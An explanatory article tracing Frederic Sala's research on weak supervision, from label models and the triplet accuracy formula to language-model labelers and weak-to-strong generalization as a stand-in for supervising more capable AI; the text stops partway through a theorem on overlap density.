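# Frederic Sala on weak supervision and weak-to-strong generalization

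## 2018 to 2021: estimating the accuracy of labelers without correct answers

Weak supervision trains machine-learning models without hand-checked labels. An ordinary classifier learns from examples that people have labeled one by one, such as an X-ray marked as showing an aggressive tumor or a comment marked as spam. In weak supervision, several cheap, error-prone sources label the examples instead, a statistical procedure works out how much weight to give each source, and the classifier trains on the combined labels. Weighting the sources is the hard step, because nobody has the correct answers to check them against. Frederic Sala, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has worked on this problem since his years at Stanford. His later papers apply the same ideas to the AI safety problem of how people can train and supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

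Sala trained as an electrical engineer and, according to KDnuggets, received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in December 2016. His work there was on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to data so that a reader can correct later errors. *Novel Coding Strategies for Multi-Level Non-Volatile Memories* presents his codes and reading thresholds for memory chips whose stored voltages drift. *Exact Reconstruction from Insertions in Synchronization Codes* (2016), written with Gabrys and colleagues, gives the number of distinct corrupted copies of a sequence that guarantees exact reconstruction of the original. Weak supervision similarly involves recovering correct labels from several noisy ones, but without knowing how accurate each labeler is. Sala took it up as a postdoctoral researcher in Christopher Ré's group at Stanford. ML Anthology, a bibliography, also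 lists two papers from that period, *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2018) and *Learning Mixed-Curvature Representations in Product Spaces* (2019). They are separate from his work on labels and concern how to represent data as points in curved spaces, which suit tree-like data better than flat ones do.

Ré's group also developed Snorkel, the software that made weak supervision popular. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020), Ré and his doctoral student Alex Ratner saw that even companies like Google and Microsoft were struggling to get enough hand-labeled data, and decided to ask experts for rules of thumb instead of labels. The company Snorkel AI launched publicly in July 2020 with Ratner as chief executive. Sala is now its chief scientist, and one of its co-founders, Paroma Varma, shares first authorship with him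 on two of the papers below.

### Labeling functions, label models and what comes after them

Experts' rules of thumb enter the system as labeling functions, which are rules, programs or models that vote on the label of a data point and may be wrong or abstain. *Snorkel* (2017) presents them as a way for users to supply domain knowledge without managing the noise and conflicts themselves. If the task is to find married couples in news text, one labeling function might vote "yes" whenever "married" appears between two names, and it would be wrong if the sentence were about a postponed wedding. Abstention matters because a clue is often informative only when it is present. In a search for television interviews with Bernie Sanders, his name in the captions is a strong sign of an interview, but its absence means little because interviewers rarely repeat a guest's name after the introduction.

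A label model is a statistical model that estimates how accurate each source is and combines the sources' votes into one label for each example, usually a probability. A classifier called the end model then trains on these labels. It takes the raw data as input, such as pixels or full text, and can classify examples on which every labeling function would abstain.

A pseudolabel is a label produced by a model and used as if it were the correct answer. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model trains on a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. People who work on it are interested in weak-to-strong generalization because humans are the weak labelers in that setting. Sala's group places much of its work under data-centric AI, the effort to improve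 models by improving their training data instead of their architecture or training algorithm.

### The triplet method

A label model's only input is a record of which sources agreed on which data points. Earlier label models fitted their parameters to this record by slow, repeated approximation. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), with Sala as third author, showed that for a broad class of models, a short formula can calculate the parameters from three sources at a time.

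Code the truth as +1 or −1, and each vote likewise. The product vote × truth is then +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average, a_i = E[vote_i × truth], is the source's accuracy on a stretched scale: 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for a coin flip, −1 for a source that is always wrong. The ordinary accuracy is (1 + a_i)/2. Nobody can compute a_i directly, because the truth is hidden. But suppose that sources 1 and 2 make their errors independently. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

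a₁ × a₂ = E[vote₁ × truth] × E[vote₂ × truth] = E[vote₁ × vote₂ × truth²] = E[vote₁ × vote₂].

The truth drops out because its square is 1 either way. What remains on the right is a number that anyone can calculate from the votes; call it E₁₂. A third independent source supplies E₁₃ = a₁a₃ and E₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the first two of these quantities and dividing by the third leaves a₁², and hence

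|a₁| = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃).

Repeating this step with the indices swapped gives |a₂| and |a₃|. The cancellation depends on yes-or-no labels, so rankings and other structured labels needed separate work from 2022 on.

The formula does not determine the signs. Three sources that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as three that are wrong that often, so telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the data. *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data* (Sala, Varma and colleagues, 2019) states the usual assumption that, on average, a group of connected sources agrees with the true labels more often than chance. This is a safe assumption for rules written by a competent radiologist, but much less so for questions on which most labelers share a misconception, and the votes alone cannot test it.

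Take the three sources just mentioned, with a = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their pairwise products are E₁₂ = 0.48, E₁₃ = 0.32 and E₂₃ = 0.24. From those three numbers alone, |a₁| = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, which is 90% accuracy, and the other two come back correctly in the same way. The label model can now turn each pattern of votes into a probability. With both labels equally common, the patterns look like this:

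| Votes | Share of data points | Chance that source 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 99% |
| 1 and 2 against 3 | 23% | 94% |
| 1 and 3 against 2 | 15% | 84% |
| 1 against 2 and 3 | 11% | 49% |

In the last row, the other two sources outvote source 1, the most accurate of the three. Source 1 is right and the others are wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 of the data, and the reverse holds on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, so source 1 is right with probability 0.054/0.110, or about 49%. A plain majority vote would pick the more probable label in every row of this table, but the end model would then be trained on near-certain labels and labels barely more likely to be right than wrong as if they were equally reliable.

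With real data, the E's are averages over a finite sample. Fu and colleagues' bound on the resulting error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabeled data points, the same rate as in ordinary supervised learning. But the bound also includes a factor of 1/a⁵, where a is the smallest of the a_i, so halving the weakest source's a makes it 32 times looser. They credit the idea of using triplets to earlier work, including work on crowd workers. Their own additions include handling sources that abstain and analyzing what happens to the end model.

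Their system, FlyingSquid, estimated its parameters 170 times faster on average than data programming, the earlier Snorkel approach, on three benchmark tasks. The gains in quality were smaller. End models trained on FlyingSquid's labels beat those trained on data programming's by 4.9 F1 points at finding spouses in news text, 0.5 at spotting spam and 1.6 at judging the sentiment of posts about the weather. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. On the weather task, which had 103 sources, majority vote scored the same as data programming.

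In the same experiments, the end model scored higher than the label model that had produced its training labels on six of seven tasks, by as much as 11.3 points. In one task, the sources identified television commercials by crude signs such as the black frames around them. A deep network trained on the resulting labels learned subtler visual features and scored 92.3, compared with 88.4 for the labels. The exception was the search for Sanders interviews, where the sources included a face classifier already trained on thousands of pictures of him, and the end model did not quite match it. The gains on the other six tasks are examples of weak-to-strong generalization, though they were not called that at the time. In 2024, Sala and two co-authors linked this kind of gain to overlap density, a property of the data.

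### When one source copies another

Everything above assumes that the sources make independent errors. If source 3 instead copies every vote from source 2, its true accuracy becomes 80%, and the observable products become E₁₂ = 0.48, E₁₃ = 0.48 and E₂₃ = 1. The formula then gives |a₁| = √(0.48 × 0.48 / 1) = 0.48, or 74% accuracy for a source that is right 90% of the time. For source 2 it gives √(0.48 × 1 / 0.48) = 1, or 100% accuracy, because from the votes alone, two sources that always agree look the same as two independent sources that are never wrong.

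Sources 1 and 2 disagree on 26% of the data, and source 1 is right in 69% of those cases. The label model always outputs the copied pair's label, with complete confidence, so its labels are 80% accurate, worse than source 1 alone.

The copy distorts both the label model's accuracy estimates and its counting of the votes, so correcting the accuracies would not be enough. Suppose the label model had the true figures of 90%, 80% and 80% but still treated the three votes as independent. When source 1 disagreed with the other two, the model would compare 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 with 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 and give source 1 a 36% chance of being right. The true figure is still 69%.

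Near-duplicate rules cause more trouble in practice than exact copies, which are easy to spot and delete. Two programmers may write almost the same rule, or several rules may consult the same database. Early systems relied on users to declare such dependencies by hand, which *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) notes is hard to do, and researchers turned to inferring them from the votes. Varma, Sala and colleagues offered one of the main methods in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019), a year before the triplet paper.

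The difficulty is that all decent sources agree with one another more than chance would allow, simply because they all track the truth. The question is which pairs agree more than their shared link to the truth explains. Varma and colleagues start from the covariance matrix of the votes, a table of how each pair of sources varies together, and invert it. If the truth were one of the recorded variables, the inverse would have a zero wherever two sources were independent given everything else, and one could read the dependencies straight off. With the truth hidden, the inverse takes the form

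Σ⁻¹ = K − zzᵀ.

Here K is the matrix of dependencies, which is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The term zzᵀ is a rank-one matrix, generated entirely from a list z of one number per source. It represents the effect on every entry of not observing the true labels. Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) separates a sparse matrix from a low-rank one when only their combination is visible. The algorithm looks for the split that best fits the observed votes while penalizing nonzero entries in the sparse part and rank in the low-rank part. It then sets small entries of K to zero and passes the pairs of sources whose entries remain nonzero to the label model as dependencies.

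The previous method, by Stephen Bach and others in 2017, needed on the order of m log m unlabeled data points for m sources. Varma and colleagues show that d² log m is enough if one cluster of strongly correlated sources dominates the rest, where d is the largest number of other sources that any one source is tied to. This matches the best possible rate when the correct labels are known. Under a milder condition, the number of points needed still grows more slowly than m.

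These results apply to large collections of sources, however. The paper's condition for the split to have a unique solution requires at least 41 sources, even if no source depends on more than one other and all are equally accurate. The four real tasks had between 3 and 33 sources. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so the method may well work with fewer sources, but the evidence for this is experimental. Compared with a label model that assumed independence, the method raised the end model's F1 score on every task, by 2.2 to 4.6 points and by 3.8 on average. In the bone-tumor task, it found two groups of three rules that made sense, because the rules in one group all measured the sharpness of the lesion's edge and those in the other all measured its shape.

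The same failure recurs when language models are the labelers. Developers now often use panels of language models to grade other models' answers, and these judges share biases, such as a preference for long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), with Sala as last author, again separates a sparse part from a low-rank part. But a bias common to all the judges is a second hidden variable alongside true quality, so the low-rank part now contains at least two factors, and the scores alone don't show which one is quality. By default, *CARE* treats the strongest shared factor as quality, and the paper suggests using a small set of human-rated examples where that is doubtful. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. The default rule has the same weakness as the 2019 sign assumption, because if length affected a panel's scores more than quality did, the method would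 measure length instead of quality.

Video brings a different kind of dependence, because neighboring frames tend to share a label and sources may label single frames, windows of frames or whole scenes. Sala and colleagues modeled these dependencies in a system named Dugong, which solves equations much like the triplet ones at each level. On five tasks, end models trained on Dugong's labels beat those trained on a small hand-labeled set by an average of 16.0 F1 points, and those trained with data programming by 24.2. Two tasks, Sanders interviews and basketball videos, account for nearly all of the average advantage over data programming; on the other three, it was between 0.6 and 5.1 points.

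### What a few correct answers are worth

More data does not remove the effect of a copied source. In the example above, 0.48, 0.48 and 1 are the exact values that an infinite supply of votes would give, so more votes only bring the estimates closer to the wrong answer. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021), which Sala co-wrote, developed this into a general account of when correct labels are worth obtaining.

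They compare two ways to estimate the accuracies. The first applies the triplet formula to many unlabeled points, and the second counts how often each source is right on a few labeled points. Dependence between sources biases the first estimate by an amount of order d/m, where d is now the number of dependent pairs that the model leaves out and m is the number of sources. It does not affect the second estimate, because that method looks at one source at a time. Both approaches then double-count copied votes. If the sources are independent, a labeled point is worth a fixed multiple of an unlabeled one. If they are not, its relative value keeps growing with the size of the unlabeled set, because the unlabeled estimate has stopped improving.

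Chen and colleagues also found that taking the median of a source's accuracy estimates over all its triplets partly protects against copied sources, without needing labels. Fu and colleagues had already observed that using one randomly chosen triplet per source scored 23.8 points lower on average than using the mean or median over all of them. With ten sources, each source belongs to 36 triplets. If source 3 copies source 2, only 8 of source 2's 36 triplets include source 3. Those 8 put source 2's accuracy at 100%, but the other 28 give the correct 80%, so the median is 80%. The proof requires more than five sources and fewer than (m − 1)(m − 2)/4 dependent pairs, where m is the number of sources. For ten sources, that means fewer than 18 dependent pairs.

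Three sources give only one estimate of each source's accuracy, so taking the median doesn't help. Knowing about the copy doesn't help either, because dropping source 3 leaves only a₁ × a₂ = 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 80% and 90%, or 74% and 100%. If a source belongs to no independent triple, this method cannot recover its accuracy from unlabeled data.

The test on real data used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and simple rules that voted based on the presence of positive or negative words. The rules recognized one kind of review better than the other, so the researchers needed a more elaborate version of the triplet formula, with a separate accuracy for each label. With 40,000 unlabeled reviews, the label model reached an F1 score of 64.81. The median correction raised that to 68.12, while estimating the accuracies from 40,000 correct labels gave 71.79. The correction closed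 a little under half of the gap, and the scores had levelled off by that point. Chen and colleagues had expected the correction to be incomplete, since real sources tend to have many small dependencies that a median cannot filter out.

Forty labeled reviews gave a score of 64.70, about the same as 40,000 unlabeled reviews without the correction. With 120 labeled reviews, the score was 68.92, better than the corrected method on the full unlabeled set. Combining the two estimates raised it to 69.64.

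## 2022 to 2024: new kinds of labels, and language models as labelers

Sala's research group at Wisconsin, the Sprocket Lab, works on data-centric AI, models that need less data and computing power, and learning from limited or noisy labels.

Some of the papers on Sala's publication list have little to do with labeling. *NAS-Bench-360* (2022), with Renbo Tu as first author, is a benchmark for software that designs neural networks automatically. *Skill-it!* (2023), with Mayee Chen as first author, treats a language model's training data as a collection of skills and looks for a good order in which to teach them. The list has no paper on cross-modal fine-tuning, which adapts a model trained on one type of data to another. The 2023 paper of that name is by Junhong Shen, Ameet Talwalkar and others, some of whom worked with Sala on *NAS-Bench-360*.

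### Rankings and ratings

The triplet method relies on the fact that two votes on a yes-or-no question either agree or disagree. Many labels are not like that. Two rankings of five films may match on most pairs of films and differ on one, and a method that only counts exact matches would treat this near miss the same as a complete reversal. Shin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, replaced agreement with distance. Their label model assumes that a source is less likely to output a label the further that label is from the truth:

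probability of the votes ∝ exp(−θ₁ d(vote₁, truth) − θ₂ d(vote₂, truth) − …).

Here d is the distance between two labels and θ is a source's reliability. A source with a large θ rarely outputs a label far from the true one, and a source with θ = 0 outputs labels at random. For rankings, d is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of item pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

To estimate the θ's without knowing the true ranking, the method turns each ranking into a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each pair of items. With three films, the ranking A-B-C becomes (+1, +1, +1), for "A before B", "A before C" and "B before C". The ranking B-A-C becomes (−1, +1, +1). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing gives 1, which is the number of pairs (3) minus twice the number that the rankings order differently (1). This relation holds for any two rankings, so the method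 can convert between agreement on pairs and distance. A version of the triplet method then estimates how often each source is right about each pair, which gives the source's average distance from the hidden true ranking and therefore its θ. The label model picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the sources' rankings, weighting each distance by the source's θ. With equal weights, this is the Kemeny rule, an old method for combining voters' rankings and the counterpart of a majority vote.

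Numerical labels allow a simpler calculation. If the sources' errors are independent and average zero, the average squared distance between two sources' labels is the sum of their error variances. Suppose three websites rate the same films, and the average squared distances are 5 between sites 1 and 2, 10 between sites 1 and 3, and 13 between sites 2 and 3. Site 1's error variance is then (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1, and the same calculation gives 4 and 9 for sites 2 and 3. Shin and colleagues used this simplification in their film experiments, for rankings as well as ratings. The general method's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four.

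In one experiment, the task was to rank films by their average rating on the website TMDb, and the sources were the ratings on IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and MovieLens. A model trained on the combined rankings scored 0.227 on Kendall tau distance, where lower is better. Training on all of the true rankings gave 0.228, and training on a tenth of them gave 0.273. The unweighted Kemeny rule did as well as the label model because all three sources were good. When the researchers added three bad sources, the label model's score worsened to 0.244 and the Kemeny rule's to 0.250. The learned weights reduced the harm from the bad sources, but leaving those sources out would have been better, since IMDb alone had scored 0.229. The test was also easy, because different websites' ratings of a film are already close to each other.

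*Geometry-Aware Adaptation for Pretrained Models* (2023) uses distances between labels to let a pretrained classifier predict classes missing from its training data. Its authors include Nicholas Roberts, Xintong Li and, as last author, Sala.

### When cheap labels mislead

The label models described so far give each source a single average accuracy, which can be high even when the source is nearly useless for one group of people. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that labels loan applications using a credit-score threshold. Immigrants have usually had less time to build up a credit history, so the threshold may work badly for them while working well for other applicants. This bias can arise even if a model trained on the true labels would be perfectly fair.

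*Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022), which Mayee Chen and Daniel Fu led and Sala co-wrote, had already allowed a source's accuracy to vary. It divides the data into regions of similar points and estimates accuracy separately in each. The 2023 paper instead models each source as most accurate at a central point and less accurate further away. Shin and colleagues prove that as a group moves away from the center, the source's accuracy on it falls toward 50%, which is no better than guessing. In a census dataset, one of their sources was 90% to 100% accurate on one group and 60% to 70% on the other.

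Their correction first runs the triplet method on each group separately to see which group each source labels better. If the gap is large, it maps the members of the badly labeled group onto the other group using optimal transport, which moves one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Each mapped point then takes the source's vote for its nearest neighbor in the other group. In the bank example, an immigrant would get the vote that the rule gave to a comparable applicant with a longer credit history.

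On a bank-marketing dataset, this raised accuracy from 67.4% to 89.2%. The demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction, fell from 54.3 percentage points to 9.5. The F1 score rose only from 25.8 to 30.4. A simpler variant, which skips the transport step and copies votes from nearest neighbors in the other group, reached an F1 score of 55.0 with almost the same accuracy and gap. It therefore looks like the better choice for this dataset.

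Other datasets gave mixed results. On the census data, the transport variant that was most accurate on the bank data lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 56.0% and nearly doubled the gap. Shin and colleagues suspect that coding categories as columns of zeros and ones distorted the distances between people. On a dataset of online comments, another variant cut the gap from 56.0 points to 2.8, but F1 fell from 22.3 to 4.7, which suggests that the model found very few of the comments it was meant to find. A model that flags almost nothing treats every group alike, so the smaller gap is not much of an improvement.

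Another way to avoid bad labels is to use a model's labels only where the model is reliable. Commercial systems such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth do this with a confidence threshold, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyzed how well it works. The system trains a model on a few human labels, then uses a separate human-labeled validation set to find the confidence level above which the model's error rate stays below a target. The model labels every point above that threshold, people label some of the rest, and the cycle repeats on the points that remain.

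Even a poor model can label a lot of data this way. In the researchers' example, two classes of points form concentric circles, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. No line can separate these two, and using a single trained line to label everything gave an error rate of around 50%. But a line drawn just outside the inner circle has only outer-circle points on its far side, so the model can label those safely, and the next round can use a different line. Repeated rounds labeled almost all of the data with less than 1% error, while training one model and applying a threshold a single time labeled only about 25%.

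The drawback is that the guarantee can require a large validation set. The number of validation labels needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, the researchers allowed 10% error and supplied 10,000 human labels for training. With another 2,000 for validation, the system labeled nothing. With 10,000 validation labels, it labeled 32% of the pool at 9.0% error. That version included a safety margin for uncertainty in the estimated error. Without the margin, it labeled 44%, but the error rate was 13.4%, above the target.

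If people must label data anyway, they could train a model directly on those labels. *AutoWS-Bench-101* (Roberts, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with automated weak supervision on ten datasets, including images, text, heart recordings and malware. Each method used 100 correct labels. Automated weak supervision used them to generate labeling functions, usually small classifiers, and then combined the functions' votes. The baseline was logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, trained on the same labels.

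With the best available features for each method, the baseline had the highest accuracy on seven of the ten datasets. On YouTube spam, for example, it scored 89.2%, compared with 78.4% for the best automated method. The automated methods did best when they could use a pretrained model suited to the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs, one of them reached 78.9% using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Logistic regression on CLIP's outputs scored 68.6%, and CLIP alone scored 69.9%. CLIP was much less useful on data unlike its training images, and using it often left more points unlabeled.

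Other researchers had made a similar criticism of weak supervision with hand-written rules, showing that training on just 50 correct labels could match or beat it on many standard benchmarks. In response, *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), by Tianyi Zhang, Linrong Cai and colleagues with Sala as last author, tested weak supervision on harder tasks with more carefully written labeling functions. On many of these tasks, ordinary supervised training needed more than 1,000 labels to match it. Weak supervision therefore seems most useful when a few dozen labeled examples aren't enough to train a good model and experts can write good rules.

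### Language models as sources

With pretrained language models, researchers could get votes without asking experts for rules. The experiments below used models ranging from GPT-J (2021) to GPT-4o (2024). Much more capable models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the methods can work with newer models too.

At the time, a small change to a prompt could change many of a language model's answers. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022), by a mostly Stanford team that included Sala, used several imperfect prompts as labeling functions instead of searching for a perfect one. Suppose the task is to decide whether "John went to the park" follows from a passage about John inviting a friend to watch *Jurassic Park*. The language model first rewrites the statement as a question, such as "Did John go to the park?", and then answers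 it from the passage. Three to six versions of this procedure, with different examples and question styles, each produce one vote. A label model then combines the votes, using the 2019 method of Varma, Sala and colleagues to find which prompts make correlated errors.

Such correlations were common. In one set of prompts that differed only in their examples, two prompts' errors overlapped by 42% on average. Independent errors at 60% accuracy would overlap by 25%. Modeling the dependencies improved results on nine tasks, by 2.2 points on average. The label model scored up to 8.7 points higher than a majority vote. It did at least as well as the vote on 16 of 20 tasks and was at most 1.0 point worse on the other four.

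The main result was that GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, matched or beat the published scores of GPT-3, with 175 billion, on 15 of 20 benchmarks. Much of the improvement came from rewriting the questions. On CommitmentBank, GPT-J scored 25.0 with ordinary prompts, 83.3 with rewritten ones and 83.9 after the label model combined the answers. On Recognizing Textual Entailment, the scores were 58.8, 61.7 and 75.1, so combining the answers mattered more there. The comparison favors GPT-J, because GPT-3's scores came from ordinary prompts and might have improved with the same method. GPT-J remained well behind on questions that depend on memorized facts, scoring 19.6 on Natural Questions against GPT-3's 29.9.

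Voting across prompts has outlasted those models. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting for ordinary users, still recommends asking a question in several ways and choosing the most consistent answer. This method is closer to a majority vote than to a label model, so it doesn't correct for prompts that share the same mistake.

Asking a language model to label every data point becomes expensive with large datasets. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) had the model write labeling programs instead. The prompt describes the task and the possible labels, and the model returns a short Python function that assigns a label or abstains, for example by searching a medical abstract for words associated with lung cancer. Ten such programs vote on every data point, Snorkel's label model combines the votes, and a small neural network trains on the resulting labels. The language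 model is needed only to write the programs, which then run on an ordinary computer at almost no cost. People can also read and correct the programs, which they cannot do with a model's unexplained labels.

For a dataset of 7,569 medical documents, this cut the number of GPT-4 requests from one per document to ten in total, and the cost from over $1,200 to $0.70. In the main experiment, which used the cheaper GPT-3.5 on eight text datasets, the total cost fell from about $26 to about $0.04.

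The effect on accuracy varied much more. The paper reports an average improvement of 12.9%, but only over the five datasets that improved. Across all eight, the average relative gain was about 2.7%.

| Dataset | Score when GPT-3.5 labels each point | Score with ten GPT-3.5 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer topics | 71.6 | 96.8 |
| French book reviews | 61.1 | 69.0 |
| Medical abstracts | 31.1 | 34.6 |
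| YouTube spam | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Financial sentiment | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| Text-message spam | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 73.7 | 66.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 84.5 | 57.5 |

Keywords can be very useful for identifying the type of cancer a paper discusses, but they are a poor guide to whether a long review is favorable. When GPT-4 wrote the programs, the Yelp score rose to 82 and the IMDb score to 75. On the text-message task, ten programs from GPT-3.5 did about as well as 73 labeling functions written by people. Sala's group later used such programs to judge other models' answers.

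Images were harder. When asked for a program to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs, GPT-4o wrote one that counted blue and green pixels. The program was labeling the background, which usually but not always matches the type of bird. CLIP makes the same kind of error. To classify a photograph without further training, it converts the photograph and the class names into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. If most of its training pictures of waterbirds had water behind them, the embedding for "waterbird" partly represents water.

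RoboShot, the method in Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, removes that part. It asks a language model for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and gets an answer such as "water background" and "land background". The difference between the embeddings of these two phrases gives a direction v, and RoboShot subtracts from the photograph's embedding x whatever lies along v:

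x → x − (⟨x, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v,

where ⟨x, v⟩ is the dot product. It also asks for the true differences, such as the shape of the beak, and strengthens the embedding in those directions.

In the paper's example, a photograph of a landbird over water has the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. Water and land are opposite directions, as are waterbird and landbird. The class "waterbird" is 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird, so its similarity to the photograph is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10. The similarity for "landbird" is −0.10, so the classifier wrongly chooses "waterbird". If the language model's description is slightly inaccurate and gives the vector v = 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird, subtracting the photograph's component along v still leaves −0.02 water + 0.22 landbird. The similarity to "landbird" is then 0.14, and the classifier chooses "landbird".

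Across nine image and text datasets, RoboShot improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 15.98%, with little loss of overall accuracy. It needs no labels, but it relies on the language model to identify the right spurious features. Noisier descriptions leave more of the harmful component in the embedding. OTTER (2024), by Changho Shin, Jitian Zhao and colleagues, with Sala as last author, corrects a different fault in such classifiers. It uses optimal transport to make the share of predictions in each class match a specified distribution.

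The same group then applied this kind of editing to a language model's behavior. In *Alignment, Simplified* (first posted as *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*), Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could become more helpful without human preference data or further training. Their method, AlignEZ, starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The model describes how a helpful agent and a harmful agent would respond to a query, then writes an answer in each style. AlignEZ discards pairs of answers that are too similar and, from the remaining pairs, finds the main directions in which the model's internal activations differ between the helpful and harmful answers. While the model answers new queries, AlignEZ adjusts the activations in five layers along these directions, without changing the model's weights.

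Adila and colleagues tested this on four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of task, using GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of the unedited model. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged better exceeded the share it judged worse by 7.2 percentage points on average, and the difference was positive in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Two earlier editing methods, which used human preference data, had positive results in 12 and 9 combinations. AlignEZ also improved a model that had received conventional preference training on 1% of the available human data, bringing it level with one trained on 25%.

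A 7-point margin is modest, and it measures GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. AlignEZ also assumes, much as label models do about their sources, that the model's "helpful" answers are better than its "harmful" ones often enough for the difference between them to point in the right direction. If the model is wrong about what makes an answer to a question helpful, the edit would strengthen the mistake, and the self-generated data would not reveal it.

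## December 2024: which data lets a strong model surpass its weak supervisor

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

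Other tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, strong models recovered almost none of the gap when the supervisor was very weak, and over 40% when the two models were close in size. On the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10%. Adding a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models. No method worked on every task, though. The strong models also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the preference data often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Burns and colleagues warned that copying errors could be a bigger problem with superhuman models, which may be very good at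 predicting human mistakes. Today's models were also pretrained on human-level work, which may make their abilities unusually easy to bring out.

OpenAI's experiments mostly varied the models and the training method. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) instead asked which property of the data lets the strong model outperform its supervisor. Changho Shin, the first author, earned a doctorate under Sala and is now a postdoctoral scholar at Princeton, according to Snorkel AI.

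### Easy and hard patterns

Suppose the task is to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. Both models can recognize plain verdicts such as "wonderful" and "dull", which the paper calls easy patterns. Only the strong model can recognize irony, which is a hard pattern. A review with just a plain verdict is an easy-only point. A review that is ironic throughout is a hard-only point, and the weak model can do little better than guess its label.

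An overlap point contains both patterns, such as an ironic review that ends with "in short, it was dull". The weak model labels it correctly because of the last sentence. After training on enough of these correctly labeled reviews, the strong model learns how irony relates to the verdict. It can apply this to the hard-only reviews that its supervisor could not label.

The strong model learns little from hard-only points because their labels are so unreliable. Shin and colleagues therefore argue that the number of overlap points limits how well the model learns the hard pattern, however large the dataset is. Overlap density is the share of data points that are overlap points. In a set of 10,000 reviews with an overlap density of 5%, only 500 are much use for learning about irony.

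They checked this in a simulation, where they knew the type of every point. Both models were logistic regressions, but the weak one had its hard features set to zero. As they added overlap points five at a time, the strong model's accuracy rose most on hard-only points, where the weak model performed at chance. With very few overlap points, the strong model did worse than its supervisor even on easy-only points. Adding easy-only points did not improve accuracy on hard-only points, and adding hard-only points didn't help either because their labels were too noisy.

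This explanation requires the strong model to use information that the weak model cannot. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the possibility that the strong model makes more efficient use of knowledge it already has.

### What the main theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem builds on *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). Lang and colleagues noted that existing theory could not explain why models trained on weak labels are so often more accurate than those labels. When they applied Fu and colleagues' 2020 error bound to a simple case with 10% of the labels wrong, it guaranteed only that the trained model's error rate would be at most 36%.

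Their own theory uses neighbors, inputs that mean nearly the same thing, such as two paraphrases of a sentence. A model is robust if it usually gives neighbors the same label. If many of the mislabeled points have correctly labeled neighbors, a robust model cannot reproduce the wrong labels without also getting many of those neighbors wrong. Training on these labels therefore pushes the model toward correcting the mistakes.

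Expansion measures how far these links reach. Shin and colleagues assume links between correctly labeled overlap points and mislabeled hard-only points. If the expansion coefficient is c, then any large enough share of the correctly labeled overlap points has neighbors among at least c times that share of the mislabeled hard-only points. Their Theorem 4.1 limits the strong model's error on hard-only points:

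error ≤ D + ε − 2cε(1 − L).

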